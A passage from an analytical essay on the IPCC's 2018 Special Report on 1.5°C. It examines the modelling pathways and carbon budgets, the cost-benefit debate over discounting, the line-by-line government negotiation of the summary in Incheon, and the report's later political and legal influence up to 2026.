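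Modellers can answer that a pathway describes what would have to happen for the world to meet a limit and does not predict that it will. On this view, a pathway that needs energy crops over an area almost as large as Australia is as much a warning about the limit as an argument for it. Rogelj and colleagues made the warning explicit when they wrote that large-scale carbon dioxide removal "is unproven" and that relying on it is "a major risk". They also included pathways, such as P1, that need much less of it, and van Vuuren had led a 2018 study on ways to reach 1.5°C with less removal.

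This is a good defence of any single pathway, but a weaker one of the whole collection. A model that cannot meet the limit produces no pathway, so the published ones include only the successes. Most readers also saw a chart of falling emissions but not the assumptions about land or carbon prices behind it. P1 avoids bioenergy with carbon capture by assuming that the world will use far less energy, which may be just as hard to achieve.

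Modellers have since tried to address this weakness. In *Climate policy models need to get real about people*, Peng, Iyer, van Vuuren and colleagues urged their field to represent how societies and political systems might respond. *Feasibility of peak temperature targets in light of institutional constraints* used eight models to test the Paris limits against geophysical, technological, institutional, socio-cultural and economic constraints. The most ambitious pathways had about a 50% chance of keeping peak warming below 1.6°C. That chance fell to between 5% and 45% when the researchers allowed for constraints, above all governments' limited ability to enforce climate policy. The Special Report contains no comparable estimate.

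### Costs and benefits that nobody compared

The pathways show how to meet a temperature limit at the lowest cost, but not whether the limit is worth that cost, because the models leave out most of the damage that less warming would avoid. Rogelj and colleagues list this omission among the main limitations, along with the omission of side benefits such as cleaner air.

Allen and colleagues found, with medium confidence, that risks to economic growth are lower at 1.5°C. This finding excludes the costs of cutting emissions and both the costs and the benefits of adaptation. It therefore supports the claim that the world economy would suffer less climate damage at 1.5°C, but not the claim that the world would be richer.

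The Special Report estimates avoided damage in one chapter and some costs in another, but it does not subtract one from the other. Allen and colleagues acknowledged this as a gap in knowledge. The IPCC thus avoided putting a monetary value on human lives and lost reefs, but it also left out a comparison that many economists consider essential to choosing a limit.

### Nordhaus and the case for a higher limit

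On 8 October 2018, the day the IPCC released the Special Report, William Nordhaus was named a winner of the Nobel prize in economics for his work on the economics of climate change. Nordhaus had used 2°C as a reference case in the 1970s, but his later research pointed to a much higher figure. Unlike the IPCC report, his model, DICE, adds up the costs of cutting emissions and the damage from warming to find the policy that leaves people best off over the long run. Under this policy, the world cuts emissions until avoiding one more tonne would cost as much as the damage that tonne would do. In the 2016 version of the model, warming under this policy reached about 3.5°C in 2100.

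People who object to the 1.5°C limit on economic grounds can accept that warming is harmful. They argue that beyond some point each further cut in emissions costs more than the harm it prevents, and that the money could do more good elsewhere, for example in schools or hospitals, or in helping poor countries grow so that they can cope better with a warmer climate.

Nordhaus's result depends heavily on the discount rate. Economists commonly calculate it with a formula named after the mathematician Frank Ramsey:

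r = δ + ηg

Here r is the discount rate and g is the growth rate of income per person. The symbol δ stands for how much less someone's wellbeing counts only because it comes later, and η for how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Nordhaus used 1.5% for δ and 1.45 for η. If incomes grow by 2% a year, the discount rate is 1.5 + 1.45 × 2 = 4.4%. At this rate, $100 of damage a century from now counts as about $1.35 today.

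Nordhaus chose these values to match the returns people earn on investments. Other economists object that how people invest their own money does not settle how much the living owe to people not yet born. Moritz Drupp and colleagues surveyed experts on discounting, and the median answers were 0.5% for δ and 1 for η. With the same growth, these values give a discount rate of 2.5%, and the $100 of damage counts as about $8.50, six times as much as with Nordhaus's values.

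Hänsel, Drupp and colleagues (2020), in *Climate economics support for the UN climate targets*, put the survey answers into DICE, improved the model's representation of the climate, and raised its estimate of the damage caused by 3°C of warming from about 2% of the world's income to almost 7%. With these changes, about three-quarters of the experts' views on discounting led to an optimal policy that kept warming within 2°C, and about a third to one that met the 1.5°C limit.

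This strongly counters the claim that economics supports 3.5°C, but it only partly supports 1.5°C, since about two-thirds of the experts' views led to a higher temperature. Hänsel and colleagues also assumed that the world could remove more carbon dioxide than it emits from the middle of this century, much earlier than in Nordhaus's version. Their case for the Paris limits therefore relies partly on the same unproven removals as the pathways.

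The damage estimates matter as much as the discount rate. Both versions of DICE assume that damage rises with the square of the warming. With Nordhaus's estimate, 2°C of warming costs the world an extra 0.4% or so of its income each year compared with 1.5°C. With the higher estimate, the difference is about 1.3%. If avoiding the last half degree cost 1% of income, the benefits would exceed the cost only with the higher estimate.

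Some of the disagreement is about physics and has narrowed. Calibrating the climate in the 2016 version of DICE to the average of the main climate models lowers long-term warming by about a degree and makes the result less sensitive to the discount rate. When Barrage and Nordhaus (2024) revised the model in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, the optimal warming in 2100 fell below 3°C. The EDHEC Climate Institute's *What integrated assessment models can tell us about asset prices* describes the Paris range of 1.5–2°C as the optimum in the newest models, but that range doesn't help a government choose between 1.5°C and 2°C.

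Cost-benefit analysis can produce an exact-looking temperature, but the result depends on δ, which expresses how much the wellbeing of later generations should count. Better data could in principle settle how much damage warming does, but the choice of δ would still be a value judgement.

### The budget and the overshoot in 2026

In its next full assessment, in 2021, the IPCC put the budget for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C at 500 billion tonnes from the start of 2020. This was almost exactly what would have remained of the 2018 estimate after two more years of emissions. The Global Carbon Project, an international research group that tracks emissions, estimated in *Global Carbon Budget 2025* that 170 billion tonnes remained at the start of 2026. Most of the decline came from emissions, and the rest came from revised estimates.

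The world still emits about 42 billion tonnes a year, so by the end of 2026 about 130 billion tonnes will be left, or three years of emissions at the current rate. Staying within that amount would require emissions to fall in a straight line to zero by early 2033. In 2018, the same calculation put that date in the mid-2040s.

*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2024* (Forster et al., 2025) estimated that human-caused warming had reached 1.36°C in 2024 and was increasing by 0.27°C per decade. At that rate, warming will reach 1.5°C around 2030, the early end of the 2030–2052 range the IPCC gave in 2018. The UN Environment Programme's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* concluded that average warming would very likely exceed 1.5°C within a decade. It projected 2.3–2.5°C of warming this century if countries fully carried out their pledges.

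Governments could still bring warming back to 1.5°C after exceeding it, but lowering the temperature by a tenth of a degree would mean removing roughly 220 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, more than five years of current emissions. Allen and colleagues warned in 2018 that the removals needed to reverse an overshoot of 0.2°C or more might not be achievable. Most of the pathways to 1.5°C that remain open overshoot it substantially, and these depend most on carbon dioxide removal.

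## How governments negotiated the summary in Incheon

Governments had a say in many of the choices about how to present impacts and costs. From 1 to 6 October 2018, more than 500 people from over 130 countries met in Incheon, South Korea, where government delegates went through the Summary for Policymakers line by line. The fullest public account comes from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which The Japan Times (2023) describes as the only news organisation allowed to observe a later session of the same kind. Its reporters name the countries that spoke in the main hall but usually not those that spoke in smaller groups. *Contentious issues at IPCC 1.5°C Report approval meeting* (Bose and Raman, 2018) compares several paragraphs of the last draft with the approved text. Bose and Raman wrote it for the Third World Network, which is sympathetic to developing countries, and some of their details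 come from unnamed delegates.

### Who could change what

The IPCC had sent governments a draft on 4 June and received more than 3,600 comments on it. It issued a revised draft on 30 September, the evening before the session opened. Saudi Arabia, supported by Egypt, India, Tanzania and others, complained that its delegation had prepared using the June text. Governments often receive the final draft a day or even an hour before a session opens, according to *Politics of Approval*, a study of the process. In Incheon, delegates agreed to work from a version on screen that showed every change since June, while the authors explained the reasons for each one.

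Each part of the summary has a headline statement followed by numbered paragraphs. The co-chairs of the IPCC's working groups presented the headline, and delegates settled the paragraphs beneath it. They then returned to the headline to check that it still matched them. When delegates could not agree, those most interested moved to an informal "huddle" or a more formal "contact group" and brought back a compromise. Authors also joined these smaller meetings to answer questions and propose wording.

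Delegates could suggest any wording, but the authors could refuse an addition that the chapters did not support. Saudi Arabia asked that a sentence on long-lasting and irreversible risks also mention the many risks that are short-term and reversible. The authors replied that they could not refer to reversible risks because they had not assessed them. Bolivia asked to include indigenous peoples in a list of groups whose efforts would be needed, and an author answered that the literature did not support the statement.

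India's request for a total carbon budget was harder to refuse. The draft gave only the remaining budget, and India wanted the summary to show how much of the total had already been used. According to Bose and Raman, the report's authors first told the contact group that this was impossible, then conceded that they could calculate a total but that nothing in the chapters supported a figure. The approved text states that a total budget has "a clear scientific basis" but that the report did not assess it. Yet the same paragraph gives both past emissions and the remaining budget, so a reader can add the two and find that people have used roughly four-fifths of the total for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C.

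The authors had less power to keep supported statements in the summary. Developing countries wanted a paragraph on collective efforts to refer to the "principle of equity and fairness", and Egypt pointed to places where the underlying report used those terms. The United States objected that countries would cite the phrase in the treaty negotiations as scientifically endorsed. After more than seven hours, delegates settled on "taking into account equity as well as effectiveness". Because governments can hold up accurate statements, the selection of statements in a summary reflects what governments would tolerate, even if every statement is accurate.

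Delegates sometimes settled arguments about balance by adding information. Germany, France and others wanted to restore a sentence about the steep fall in coal use in 1.5°C pathways. Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Pakistan, Estonia and the United States opposed singling out one fossil fuel. The approved paragraph is more informative than either side's proposal because it covers coal, natural gas, renewables, nuclear power and fossil fuels with carbon capture.

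After the session, the IPCC (2018) published a list of the changes authors would make to the chapters to match the summary, and stated that none altered a substantive finding.

### Whether the mandate included 2°C

On the third day, during a discussion of drought and heavy rain, Zimbabwe objected to the emphasis on the difference between 1.5°C and 2°C and argued that the mandate was only to assess 1.5°C. Egypt agreed. Other delegates replied that the outline governments had approved in Bangkok included the comparison. Egypt raised the objection twice more over sea level, first with Zimbabwe's support and then with India's, while Singapore opposed it.

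Erik Haites, a Canadian reviewer of an earlier draft, had made a similar suggestion, proposing to shorten the summary by limiting it to statements about 1.5°C. The authors responded that comparisons with 2°C were within the mandate, according to review comments that the IPCC (2019) later published.

The objection was weak as an argument about the mandate, because the panel's own members had approved the outline, but it pointed to a real disadvantage of the comparison. Mali, Nigeria, Iraq and others asked why the paragraph on drought left out West Asia and parts of Africa, since they said there was plenty of data for those regions. The authors explained that very little of it compared the risk at 1.5°C with the risk at 2°C. A region could have a long record of drought and still be missing from the summary because nobody had studied what the extra half degree would do there.

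Egypt and Zimbabwe objected to the comparison, but delegates kept it, so the objection did not make the text more neutral or less informative. A fuller account of 1.5°C alongside the comparison would have addressed much of Egypt's concern and better served the countries missing from the drought paragraph.

Saudi Arabia used the mandate more successfully against another paragraph. The draft cited changes in temperature extremes and heavy rain between 1960–1979 and 1991–2010 as a sign that another half degree might bring further detectable changes. Saudi Arabia objected that the report's mandate was to study warming of 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels, not the effects of warming in recent decades. It later called for deleting the paragraph because it relied mainly on one source.

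The approved paragraph refers only to "some climate and weather extremes" over unspecified "time spans", so readers can no longer tell from it which extremes changed or when. It cites several lines of evidence, which addresses the complaint about a single source. Delegates also agreed to move the point about further warming to another paragraph. The dispute began over the mandate and became one about facts. The new wording is less informative and no more neutral.

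### "Benefits" and "easier to achieve"

Haiti and other Caribbean countries objected to the word "benefits" in the headline on ecosystems, though some of them were among the strongest supporters of the 1.5°C limit. Their objection was consistent with the small island states' earlier demand for "well below" 1.5°C. A country already losing its reefs at 1°C of warming has good reason to worry that others will mistake 1.5°C for a safe level.

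The countries disputed the emphasis but did not challenge the evidence. The authors reworded the text to remove a favourable word, which made it more neutral without losing any information.

On the last morning, China objected to a similar phrase. The draft said that limiting warming to 1.5°C would make it "easier to achieve" sustainable development, and China pointed out that cutting emissions could involve large trade-offs. An author replied that the wording had a strong basis in the literature, and cited ecosystems and poverty as examples where impacts would differ between 1.5°C and 2°C.

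That answer was incomplete, because whether development becomes easier overall depends both on the harm that countries avoid and on the side effects of the policies they use to avoid it, such as higher food prices if energy crops take over farmland. Delegates approved a headline statement that the avoided impacts would be greater at 1.5°C than at 2°C "if mitigation and adaptation synergies are maximized while trade-offs are minimized". China's objection was partly about facts, and the new sentence is more neutral and more accurate, though harder to read.

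Both disputed expressions appeared in the press release that the IPCC (2018) issued two days later. The phrase "clear benefits" is in its second sentence. Priyadarshi Shukla, co-chair of the working group on cutting emissions, is quoted as saying the lower limit would reduce harmful impacts, "making it easier to achieve" the UN's development goals. The release also contains the phrase "unprecedented changes in all aspects of society", whereas governments had approved a statement that the necessary transitions were unprecedented in scale but not necessarily in speed.

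The press release used the word "benefits", which delegates had spent the week removing from the summary. The IPCC could defend the word because the same sentence compares 1.5°C with 2°C, and avoiding harm is a benefit in ordinary English. Press releases also have to be short, and the IPCC's procedures do not list them among the documents that governments approve. But Haiti objected to the word because of how policymakers would understand it, and a minister is at least as likely to read news based on a press release as the summary itself.

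### The new paragraphs on costs

Saudi Arabia complained on the first day that the draft lacked information on the cost of limiting warming to 1.5°C. The United States had made a related criticism in comments that leaked before the session. It objected that the draft implied the challenges "will be minor and any trade-offs easily resolved", according to Climate Home News' *Leaked US critique of climate report sets stage for political showdown*.

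Saudi Arabia, supported by Egypt, argued that cost data were crucial for policymakers and that the chapters already contained many useful details. The authors therefore had no reason to refuse an addition, and a contact group drafted two new paragraphs, one on energy investment and one on the cost of cutting emissions.

Delegates then disagreed about which costs to show. Saudi Arabia and others wanted to express the difference between 1.5°C and 2°C as a marginal cost. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, this made the lower limit look quite expensive. Several countries asked for a clear explanation of how marginal and total costs differ, but the contact group wrote only that the literature distinguishes the two. India wanted the investment figures compared with, for example, global income or total global energy investment, but delegates approved the paragraph without such a comparison.

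The figures came from chapters already written, so the dispute was about emphasis. Despite their faults, the new paragraphs made the summary more informative and more neutral, since they set some of the costs of the lower limit beside the harm it would avoid. But without the explanation several countries requested, a reader can easily mistake the marginal cost for the total.

Delegates also deleted two investment figures from a later paragraph on energy, but kept the total. The figures were a doubling of investment in low-carbon energy and efficiency over two decades, and a fall of about 25% in investment in extracting and processing fossil fuels. The new investment paragraph describes how far renewable energy would have to grow, so the main omission is the fall in fossil fuel investment. Delegates also dropped the draft's estimate that adaptation would cost more than $22.5 billion. These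 cuts made the summary less informative, and they are hard to justify as neutral, because shrinking fossil fuel investment is one of the costs that oil exporters had said policymakers should know about.

The press release mentions neither investment nor costs.

### National pledges and the Paris Agreement

The longest dispute was over the finding that countries' nationally determined contributions would not limit warming to 1.5°C, which was awkward for most governments. Saudi Arabia, supported by Egypt, wanted the reference to these pledges removed.

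They argued that the pledges were outside the report's mandate and outline and were only potential commitments, some of which depended on outside support. Saudi Arabia added that assessing them was policy-prescriptive. The European Union replied that the outline required authors to assess the pace of efforts relative to 1.5°C, and that policymakers needed to know how the pledges compared with that limit. The Netherlands and many others considered the text relevant to policy but not prescriptive. Trinidad and Tobago and other small island states considered the assessment of the pledges critically important.

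The Saudi argument about the mandate was weak, because the outline referred to paragraph 17 of the Paris decision, where governments had themselves compared their pledges with the emissions needed to stay below 2°C. The charge of prescription is also unconvincing, since adding up the pledges shows their combined effect and leaves governments free to decide whether to change them. The point about outside support was stronger, because total emissions may be higher if some countries do not receive the money on which their pledges depend. A sentence explaining this would have improved the summary, but Saudi Arabia and Egypt asked for a deletion.

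A contact group could not agree on wording, and the argument continued through Friday night. BSS/AFP (2018) reported that Saudi Arabia was seeking to block adoption of the whole report unless governments removed or altered the passage. On Saturday, delegates considered a version that no longer mentioned the nationally determined contributions but still mentioned the Paris Agreement. Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Ecuador objected to the mention of the Agreement, while Saint Kitts and Nevis, the Marshall Islands, Grenada, Belgium and France objected to the removal of the contributions.

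The IPCC tries to decide by consensus. When consensus fails, its principles let governments that disagree with a text have their views explained and recorded. Disagreements about science go in the scientific document, and disagreements about policy or procedure go in the report of the meeting. Jim Skea, a co-chair of the working group on cutting emissions, invoked this rule, judged that the compromise had the most support and proposed accepting it. Delegates approved the text, and Saudi Arabia and Egypt asked to have their opposition recorded in the report of the meeting.

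That was the right place for a dispute about the mandate, because the two governments mainly complained that assessing the pledges was outside the IPCC's role. It also means that people who read only the summary will not see their objection. In this case, the rule prevented the two governments from vetoing a finding, although they had already obtained a change in the wording.

The approved headline refers to "current nationally stated mitigation ambitions as submitted under the Paris Agreement", but its estimate of 2030 emissions and its conclusion are the same as in the draft. The new phrase is no more neutral, since it describes the same pledges, and it is less informative because it omits the official name a reader would need to look them up. It also fits badly into its sentence, which, read literally, means that "estimates" of the outcome would lead to 52–58 billion tonnes of emissions.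 This is a clear example of the loss of clarity that O'Reilly and colleagues describe.

IPCC leaders used to deny that politics affected the summaries. *Governmental Approval*, a chapter on the process, quotes John Houghton, a member of the panel's bureau, who wrote in 2007 that nobody had changed the summaries "for political or ideological reasons". Governments did change this headline for such reasons.

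### Approval without endorsement

The working groups approved the summary on Saturday afternoon, about 22 hours behind schedule. James Ford, a lead author quoted in the University of Leeds' *The most policy relevant solution focussed report on climate change yet*, had heard that some people feared the report might not be approved, and described a "final non-stop 30-hour session". The full panel then met to accept the summary. Under IPCC procedures (IPCC, 2013), it could not change the text at this stage, because all governments had been able to take part in approving it. The panel could only note substantial disagreements and accept the summary.

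Saudi Arabia expressed "substantial disagreement" with the references to national pledges in the chapters and to the Paris Agreement in the summary, and listed the sections it considered outside the panel's mandate. Egypt repeated that the pledges, especially those of developing countries, came with conditions. The IPCC's chair, Hoesung Lee, said the draft report of the meeting would include the governments' statements.

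The United States said that accepting the report did not mean endorsing its findings, and that approving the summary did not mean endorsing all of its key messages. It also repeated that it intended to leave the Paris Agreement. According to *New IPCC report on global warming of 1.5°C adopted* (Bose, 2018), the US delegation argued that governments had not negotiated the chapters line by line, so approving a summary based on them could not count as endorsement either. It added that the literature on the impacts of 1.5°C of warming was limited.

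The argument is correct about the chapters, which governments accept without agreeing on each line. It is less convincing about the summary, because governments had just agreed on every line of it. The United States had made full use of that process, for example by keeping the "principle of equity and fairness" out of the summary, so it could hardly disown the wording.

Under the IPCC's procedures, approval means that the summary is consistent with the factual material in the chapters. A government can therefore approve the summary while doubting some of the evidence, or while accepting all of it and preferring a limit of 2°C. The approval in Incheon did not commit any country to pursuing 1.5°C. REDD-Monitor's *A storm in a Katowice tea cup* (2018) records that the US delegation restated its position at the climate conference in Katowice that December, when governments had to decide how to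 receive the report.

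## Whether the report ended up endorsing the limit

Two months after the Incheon meeting, the governments that had requested the Special Report considered it at the climate conference in Katowice, Poland. On 8 December 2018, midway through the conference, the convention's scientific advisory body discussed a paragraph drafted by its chair, Paul Watkinson, in which the parties "noted" the report and "welcomed" its authors' efforts. The Maldives, speaking for AOSIS, asked the parties to welcome the report itself. *Katowice Climate Change Conference* (Allan, Antonich and colleagues, 2018) records that the European Union, the least developed countries, Canada, South Africa and many others supported the change. The United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused it.

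According to REDD-Monitor's transcript, the Saudi delegate would not discuss the islands' proposal until somebody formally objected to the chair's text. Saint Kitts and Nevis did so, and its delegate said that if anything was "ludicrous", it was that the parties could not welcome a report they had asked for. After a huddle of more than an hour, Watkinson offered to drop the sentence with "noted" and keep the one that welcomed the experts' efforts. The EU, the Maldives, Ethiopia and Colombia, which supported the report, rejected this compromise as too weak. Headlines blamed the four oil producers for blocking the report, but what they had blocked was the word "welcome", not the compromise. Under the rules, the item moved to the next session, in June 2019.

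### What hung on the verb

Neither "noting" nor "welcoming" the report would have obliged any country to cut its emissions. But the US State Department said that welcoming it "would denote endorsement", as quoted in the Inquirer's *200 countries in climate summit ‘welcome’ scientific report*. Ayman Shasly, a senior Saudi negotiator, told Hickman (2018) in *The Carbon Brief Interview* that to note a report was to take account of it, while to welcome it was to give it "legitimacy".

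The islands also thought the choice of verb would affect later negotiations. In a statement after the talks broke down, they called for the report's findings to guide all future work under the convention. Negotiators often quote earlier decisions, so a decision that welcomed the findings would have helped anyone pressing a country to strengthen its pledge.

Shasly's complaints about the content conflict with each other. He thought the report's "storyline" made 1.5°C look achievable and hid the cost, which amounts to a charge of advocacy. In Incheon, Saudi Arabia had itself obtained two paragraphs on costs. He also complained that the authors had sent no signal that developed countries should reverse their emissions to make room for others to develop, though sending one would have meant prescribing policy.

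The conference agreed on wording at the end of its second week. The UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its twenty-fourth session* (2019) records that the parties welcomed the "timely completion" of the Special Report, thanked the IPCC for work "reflecting the best available science" and invited one another to use the information in it. C2ES (2018), an American climate policy group, reported that negotiators had removed a summary of the key findings. Elsewhere in the same decision, the parties welcomed a report on climate finance, "in particular its key findings and recommendations", so they could have welcomed the Special Report's contents in the same way but chose not to.

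### How Bonn closed the matter

Before the advisory body met again in Bonn in June 2019, the parties had made a "gentlemen's agreement" to discuss the report there and then drop it, according to TWN's *Controversy over the IPCC’s 1.5°C Special Report (SR1.5)*. If they could agree on nothing more, the outcome would be a purely procedural text, so any government that wanted a weak outcome only had to wait.

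Over seven meetings, Saudi Arabia pressed for a list of the report's knowledge gaps, including the lack of research on how impacts differ between 1.5°C and 2°C. A draft of 26 June had 16 paragraphs. One would have taken note of the 2030 emissions level needed for 1.5°C, and four dealt with gaps and methods. The EU proposed a shorter version of the later paragraphs. Saudi Arabia refused to look at it, and India called it a "bolt from the blue". Time ran out, and Watkinson replaced the draft with five paragraphs of his own.

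AOSIS resisted this text, but the EU, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and India all supported it. The UN climate secretariat issued the final wording as *Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change Special Report on Global Warming of 1.5°C* (2019). In it, the parties thank the IPCC again, repeat that the report "reflects the best available science" and agree that their work on the item is complete. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 17–27 June 2019* (2019) concluded that the parties had not discussed the substance of the findings. TWN's fuller account suggests that they did argue about substance, but mostly about what the report lacked.

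Climate Foresight's *Climate Science is Not Negotiable* reports that Lois Young of Belize, who chaired AOSIS, called disregarding or qualifying the best available science "tantamount to climate denialism". This was too harsh as a criticism of the list of knowledge gaps, which the IPCC had included because governments told it to. Such a list helps researchers decide what to study next when it appears in a scientific chapter. But a country could use a list in a government decision as an excuse to ignore the findings, and Young had good reason to resist that.

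The thanks may have mattered more than they seemed to. IDDRI's *What happened at the Bonn International Climate Meeting (UNFCCC-SB50)?*, an analysis from a French policy institute, points out that Article 4 of the Paris Agreement encourages countries to cut emissions in line with the best available science. The parties had declined to endorse any of the report's findings, but they had twice recognized it as meeting that standard.

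### Recommending a limit and treating it as legitimate

Governments argued in Katowice and Bonn over whether to endorse the IPCC's report, and some scholars ask whether the IPCC endorsed the governments' limit. *A history of the 1.5°C target* (Cointe and Guillemot, 2023) says that the panel "endorsed this policy-driven target when it produced" the Special Report. "Endorsed" could mean that the IPCC recommended 1.5°C, treated it as a legitimate goal, or made it the standard by which other people judge climate policy.

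The IPCC did not recommend the 1.5°C limit. Its report compared the risks of 1.5°C and 2°C of warming and described what would have to happen for the world to meet the limit. Governments had written the question, including the comparison with 2°C, and their delegates had spent a week checking the summary for anything that suggested a policy prescription.

Provost thinks the report nonetheless came closer to prescribing policy than many earlier ones, because its authors put all the pathways in one framework and compared them on the same measures. He approves of this. If an honest account of costs and benefits makes one option look best, he argues, the IPCC should not hide the fact, and a vague account can steer governments towards a bad policy while looking neutral. His example is bioenergy with carbon capture. The IPCC's previous assessment included a pathway that relied on it heavily, and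 few people outside the field realised how much land that would take. The Special Report included the figures. This is a good defence of how the authors compared routes to 1.5°C, but it doesn't extend to the choice of 1.5°C over 2°C, because they never weighed the full costs of that choice against its benefits.

Rolf Lidskog and Göran Sundqvist make a stronger charge in *Influence*, part of a book on the IPCC (De Pryck and Hulme, 2022). They describe the Special Report as having a "more solution-oriented and prescriptive role" than its predecessors, and argue that when many pathways include nuclear power or carbon dioxide removal, readers will conclude that the panel is advocating them. They may be right about how readers respond. At Katowice, an IPCC co-chair was already explaining that nobody had told developing countries to give up coal at once (Eco-Business, *We’re not suggesting developing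 countries stop using coal immediately, says IPCC co-chair*). But Lidskog and Sundqvist's objection concerns the means of reaching 1.5°C, and they want the IPCC to give more advice. They think its pathways assume ambitious technological change but too little social change. The panel could correct that bias without taking a view on the limit.

The charge that the IPCC treated 1.5°C as legitimate is harder to answer. Other researchers have argued that the Special Report normalised a contested goal by moving the debate from whether 1.5°C was sensible to how the world could meet it. They see a precedent in the IPCC's 2005 report on carbon capture and storage. The panel had paid little attention to the technology in the 1990s, but after that report experts and officials widely accepted it as a main option for cutting emissions.

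IPCC authors can study a temperature without approving of it, as they have for years in describing worlds 4°C warmer. For the 2018 report, however, governments also asked for pathways to 1.5°C, and an author who works out how to reach a goal has to treat it as worth reaching, at least for the exercise. By finding such pathways, modellers turned a limit that many scientists had dismissed into one that officials could plan for.

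Declining the request would not have been neutral either, because the panel would have been telling the world that scientists considered the limit a fantasy. In this sense the panel did endorse 1.5°C, but most of the responsibility lies with the governments that adopted it. Shasly complained to Hickman that the usual order had been reversed, with "governments telling science what to do". He was right that the request came from governments, but the IPCC's own rule forbids the order he preferred, in which science tells governments what to do.

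### How "if" became "must"

The Special Report's influence as a standard depended on how other people used its numbers. On the day of publication, the Guardian reported in a headline that the world had 12 years to limit a climate change catastrophe. The 12 years run from 2018 to 2030, the year by which carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45% in the pathways to 1.5°C. The year 2030 was convenient for comparison because most national pledges ran until then, but it has no special physical significance.

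Campaigners turned the report into a countdown. In January 2019 Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, then a new member of the US Congress, said young people feared the world would end in 12 years if nobody dealt with climate change. A few months later Myles Allen, a coordinating author of the report's opening chapter, asked protesters to stop saying that something terrible would happen in 2030. He pointed out that damage was already happening and that the IPCC had not identified 1.5°C as a threshold for catastrophe.

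The geographer Mike Hulme and several other social scientists went further and argued that the IPCC itself should publicly challenge the deadline. This was a reasonable request, because the panel's rule against recommending policy does not prevent it from correcting a misreading of its own findings.

Journalists often left out the condition attached to a finding. The Inquirer's report from Katowice mentioned the IPCC's "suggestion" that the world needs to phase out fossil fuels by 2050. The IPCC had not suggested this, and many of its 1.5°C pathways still use some fossil fuels in that year. Climate Foresight credited the authors with demonstrating that the world could still stay below 1.5°C, but they had written that there was "no single answer" to whether it could. Eco-Business wrote that world leaders had committed in Paris to limiting warming to 1.5°C, when they had promised only to pursue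 efforts to do so.

Legislators also attributed the limit to the IPCC. In February 2019 Ocasio-Cortez introduced a resolution in the US House of Representatives calling for a Green New Deal, a programme of public investment in clean energy and jobs. Provost describes it as largely structured around the Special Report's findings. Its preamble lists as an IPCC finding that global temperatures "must be kept below 1.5 degrees Celsius" to avoid the most severe impacts. The sponsors were entitled to reach that conclusion, but it was theirs, not the IPCC's. The preamble then gives the cut required by 2030 as 40 to 60%, the range from the report's summary, but applies it to all greenhouse gases, when the IPCC's figure was for carbon dioxide alone.

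It is hard to blame the authors for all of this, since a reader who ignores the word "if" can turn any conditional finding into an instruction. But the summary made that mistake easy. It gave a few round numbers, 45% by 2030 and net zero around 2050, that people could quote without the pathways behind them, and it gave no comparable figures for the sacrifices those pathways might involve.

### Strikes, pledges and the Glasgow pact

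Greta Thunberg began her school strike outside the Swedish parliament in August 2018, seven weeks before the Special Report came out, so the report gave the youth climate movement something to demand but did not start it. When Thunberg appeared before the US Congress in September 2019, she submitted the report in place of her own testimony and asked members to listen to the scientists. Readers who take a report as a complete argument for action have usually added the value judgement themselves without noticing.

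Of all national targets, Britain's shows the report's influence most clearly. A week after the report came out, ministers asked their official climate advisers to reconsider the country's 2050 target in light of it. The advisers recommended net zero emissions by that year, and the new target became law on 27 June 2019, the same day that negotiators in Bonn agreed to stop discussing the report.

The report had less influence on other net-zero pledges. In 2017, the year before it was published, Sweden passed a law to reach net zero by 2045. Governments had already agreed in the Paris Agreement to aim for a balance between emissions and removals in the second half of the century. China later chose 2060 and India 2070, well after the 1.5°C pathways reach net zero. Both countries adopted the goal of net zero but not the IPCC's timetable, which applies to the world as a whole and does not specify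 how countries should share the work.

The Glasgow Climate Pact of November 2021 is better evidence because governments copied the report's numbers into it. They recognised that limiting warming to 1.5°C requires carbon dioxide emissions to fall by 45% from their 2010 level by 2030 and to reach net zero around mid-century. In Bonn they had failed to agree on a paragraph that merely took note of a 2030 figure. In a separate sentence of the pact, they resolved to pursue further efforts to limit warming to 1.5°C. Much of the press coverage was less careful to separate the conditional finding from the political decision.

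Provost's history of special reports offers one explanation for the delay. He argues that a report published just before a conference rarely changes the outcome, because countries have already fixed their positions, and that it should ideally appear before the previous year's conference. By 2021 negotiators had had three years to consider the Special Report's figures. But the United States also had a new president who supported the Paris Agreement, the IPCC had published another major assessment that August, and the British hosts had made "keep 1.5 alive" the slogan of the conference. The pact used the report's figures, but that does not show that the report persuaded governments to adopt them.

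### The court's opinion

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, gave an advisory opinion on what international law requires states to do about climate change. The General Assembly had requested the opinion after a campaign led by Vanuatu, a Pacific island state and AOSIS member. The judges concluded that 1.5°C was the parties' "agreed primary temperature goal" under the Paris Agreement, even though the treaty's firmer wording applies to "well below 2°C". Advisory opinions do not bind states, but they influence national courts and negotiations.

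The court reached its conclusion by interpreting the treaty in light of what the parties had later agreed, including in Glasgow. It used IPCC reports as evidence about the climate, but did not find that science had established 1.5°C as the right limit. The Special Report therefore influenced the limit's legal status mostly indirectly, because governments included its figures in their decisions and the judges relied on those decisions.

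De Pryck has warned, in work cited by Lidskog and Sundqvist, that links between IPCC reports and climate policies are "claimed rather than shown". The warning applies to much of what people credit to the Special Report. The report's effect is easiest to show where someone asked for advice because of it, as in Britain, or reproduced its figures, as in Washington and Glasgow. Resistance to the report is weaker evidence of its effect. ECIU's *COP24*, a commentary from a British think tank, argues that Saudi Arabia refused to welcome the report because it recognised the start of "the fossil fuel endgame". This may explain the Saudi position, but it would show only what the Saudi government expected the report to do.

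Without the Special Report, 1.5°C would still have been in the treaty, and the islands would have kept campaigning for it. But they would have had no figure for 2030 and no date for net zero, and it is hard to see how the limit could have become a standard for judging national pledges without either. The IPCC endorsed 1.5°C in this practical sense by answering the question governments had asked, and it could have avoided doing so only by giving a less useful answer.

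### Passing the limit in 2026

On 2 September 2026 the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) published a report concluding that warming would exceed 1.5°C within the next few years and that the best remaining option had shifted "from avoiding overshoot to navigating it". Al-Monitor (2026) called this the first assessment in which a UN agency had said so unambiguously. The change was smaller than it sounds, since the lead author on UNEP's emissions report a year earlier had said of overshoot that "we can no longer totally avoid it", as Dawn reported.

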